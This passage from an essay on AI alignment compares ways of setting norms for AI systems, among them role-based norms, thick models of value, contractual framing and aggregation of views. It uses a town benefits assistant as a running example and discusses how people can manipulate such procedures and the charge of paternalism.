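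### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. They see no need for every system to follow a single ranking of humanity's preferences. A town's benefits assistant, a tutor and a medical adviser would then follow different norms, much as a clerk, a teacher and a doctor do.

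They think that current methods fail to separate what raters prefer all things considered from what they judge right for the assistant's role, much as a rating can mix a person's views as a consumer and as a citizen. Asking raters what a good assistant in this role should do separates the two. The role also helps with situations no rater has seen, because people already know a good deal about what a role such as a clerk's is for.

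However, established roles can include bad norms, and the town's assistant has no exact human predecessor. A clerk who remembers a few hundred cases can keep them confidential by saying nothing, but an assistant that searches every record at once can reveal a secret by combining harmless facts. The parties to a negotiation may also want incompatible things. A landlords' association and a family behind on its rent both have a stake in the benefits office, and an agreement between them could reflect which side would lose less by walking away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to contractualism, a family of theories about which principles people could accept or justify to one another, but contractualists disagree about what people may reasonably refuse.

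### Models of value that include institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards for AI systems alone are not enough, because the companies and governments that run them respond to their own incentives. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, which a social network measures as engagement, the company reports as daily active users, and investors see as quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out some of what she wanted, so a system that faithfully serves the company can trap her in endless scrolling. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time.

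For this, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how values and norms are structured and what supports them. A preference ordering leaves out people's reasons, as the vote on the northern streets did. It can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not that the first thinks free speech helps people find the truth and the second wants to protect people's dignity. The groups therefore have no reasons to debate. Written principles do contain reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that plain text has no fixed structure, so a language model may interpret the same sentence as a value, a rule or a slogan.

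For the rule about records, a thick model might list "keep benefit claims confidential" as a norm of the office, link it to the value of being able to ask for help without shame, and note that the claimant can waive it. If someone later asks whether the assistant may tell a charity about a claim, the assistant can reason from that value. If the town began paying benefits to everyone, so that a claim no longer revealed anything, the same value would explain why the norm mattered less.

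Moral Graph Elicitation, which three of the same researchers designed, is one of the few existing examples of the approach, which Edelman and colleagues acknowledge is still mostly theoretical. A defender of preferences can add that many economists already exclude choices made under addiction or misinformation. Edelman and colleagues reply that such exclusions rely on ideas about what is good for people, and that these ideas come from outside the theory of preferences. This seems right, but it means that their own models need those ideas too, and that somebody has to supply them.

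Karolina Stańczak and colleagues took a related view in 2025, drawing on economics and law. They compare the instructions developers give a model to an incomplete contract. No contract between the town and a repair firm can cover every burst pipe, so the parties rely on custom, professional standards and, if necessary, a court to fill the gaps. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that alignment should rely on similar social, economic and contractual frameworks, and that the public can help fill the gaps in a system's objectives. This makes sense for a town office that already has an appeals process. It offers less protection to someone whose confidential information has already been disclosed, because court-awarded damages can't make her neighbours forget what they learned.

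### Moving the moral choice somewhere else

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argued in 2025 that aggregating people's views only relocates the moral choices developers have to make. Their objection applies to every procedure here. A developer who doesn't want to decide whether the assistant may tell the landlord can ask the public instead. But she then has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, which answers to leave out and how to combine the rest, and each of these decisions can change the result.

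In these examples, the order of three votes determined whether the hospital got its records, and the voting rule determined which century's advice a mixed jury gave. The interviewers in Moral Graph Elicitation decide what counts as a value before anyone compares values. Freedman likewise admits that with juries, an "appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

This objection refutes the claim that such a procedure is morally neutral, but it doesn't show that the procedure is useless. A constitution also moves decisions from current officeholders to the people who wrote the rules, and few would say that it therefore achieves nothing. If the town council debates how to choose the panel, publishes the voting rule and can change both at the next election, residents have a way to object that they lack when an engineer picks a loss function.

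### How people can manipulate the result

People can also manipulate the result by choosing whom to ask and how to count, most simply by controlling who takes part. If 5% of residents use the benefits office, a panel of 145 will include about seven of them on average, and quotas for age and religion won't bring in more. The panel would resemble the town but leave out most of the people who know what the office does. An official who wanted a lenient rule on sharing records would have no reason to correct this, and might not notice it.

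Voters can also misreport their views. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and can elect at least three different options either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. Letting a randomly chosen resident decide would remove that reason, but few people would want a town's rules to depend on one draw.

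Asking for reasons creates another opportunity to manipulate the decision. If the committee votes on the two conditions and infers the conclusion, the town shares the records. Bill opposes this because he thinks that people did not consent, though he believes that the use serves the public. If he falsely denies that it does, only Anna accepts the first condition, and the town refuses the hospital. The official record will then state that the research was of no public benefit. Bill would have had no motive to lie if the committee had voted only on the conclusion.

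Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their cards are harder to fake because people have to describe in detail how they make a kind of choice, which is difficult if they have never made it. That may stop people from repeating slogans. But Klingefjord and colleagues put off the question of hackers and determined opponents, and anyone could now ask a language model to write a convincing account of a value. This doesn't make RLHF safer, since a third party can bribe or influence raters too, and a bad vote is easier to find in a public list of statements than in a few hundred thousand comparisons.

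### Is this just better aggregation?

A defender of aggregation can accept nearly everything in these proposals, because each method turns individual input into a collective result, as any aggregation rule does. The public constitution counts votes, the Habermas Machine combines predicted rankings, and the moral graph collects opinions about which of two cards is wiser. Even a negotiated norm needs the agreement of the people who negotiate it. The defender can say that the critics have followed his own advice to improve the questions and the formula.

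This description is hard to dispute, and it should reassure anyone who worried that the alternative to counting preferences was rule by philosophers. But the defender has conceded a lot. He began by defending a method that fits one score to people's choices between answers. He now accepts that people should state principles and give reasons, that they may revise both after hearing from others, and that a group may need to overrule a majority so that the group's reasons support its decisions.

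The last of these concessions may give up too much. The workers who settled the conditions first would buy the guard against electrocution even though all three opposed it. If their votes express what they prefer, that decision violates the Pareto principle, which Kaplow and Shavell treat as fixed. A defender who agrees with Kaplow and Shavell must always let unanimous conclusions override the group's reasoning, so he can't promise that the group's stated reasons will support what it does. If he lets the reasoning prevail, he can still call the procedure aggregation, but it no longer aims to give people what they want.

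Later evidence can also show that a rule adopted for stated reasons is wrong, even though it couldn't overturn a correct count showing that 60% of residents prefer the informative answer. Residents might support a rule because they believe it protects people who ask for help, and somebody might then find that applications for rent relief fell by half after the assistant began telling landlords about claims. That finding counts against the rule even if every resident still supports it. People ordinarily treat public standards this way, and a procedure that records reasons allows them to. A defender of counting preferences can respond that residents would change their votes once they heard the evidence, and usually he will be right. But they would be changing their votes because the rule had already failed by its own standard before anyone voted again.

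### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who looks for something deeper than people's preferences risks deciding what is good for them. Edelman and colleagues want models that distinguish values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. Most people would welcome this if it stopped an app from exploiting a compulsion, but someone has to decide that a man's fondness for gossip or gambling is not one of his values, and he may disagree. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. A model that classified some people's sincere convictions as noise would be less harmless than a grammar, and the history of officials who claimed to know what the poor really needed gives reason to worry.

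Some procedures are more open to this charge than others. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the participants themselves judge which values are wiser, and they have a chance to see their own views on the cards. An expert panel that corrected their answers afterwards would be much harder to defend. It also matters whether the result governs an institution or a person. If residents decide that the benefits office must keep confidences, they limit what the office may do, but a claimant who doesn't care about secrecy can still tell her neighbours whatever she likes.

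Aggregating preferences can also be paternalistic, since it can produce an assistant that presses the eighty-year-old woman to move into a care home. A norm that leaves the decision to her interferes with her less, even if a committee wrote it without a vote.
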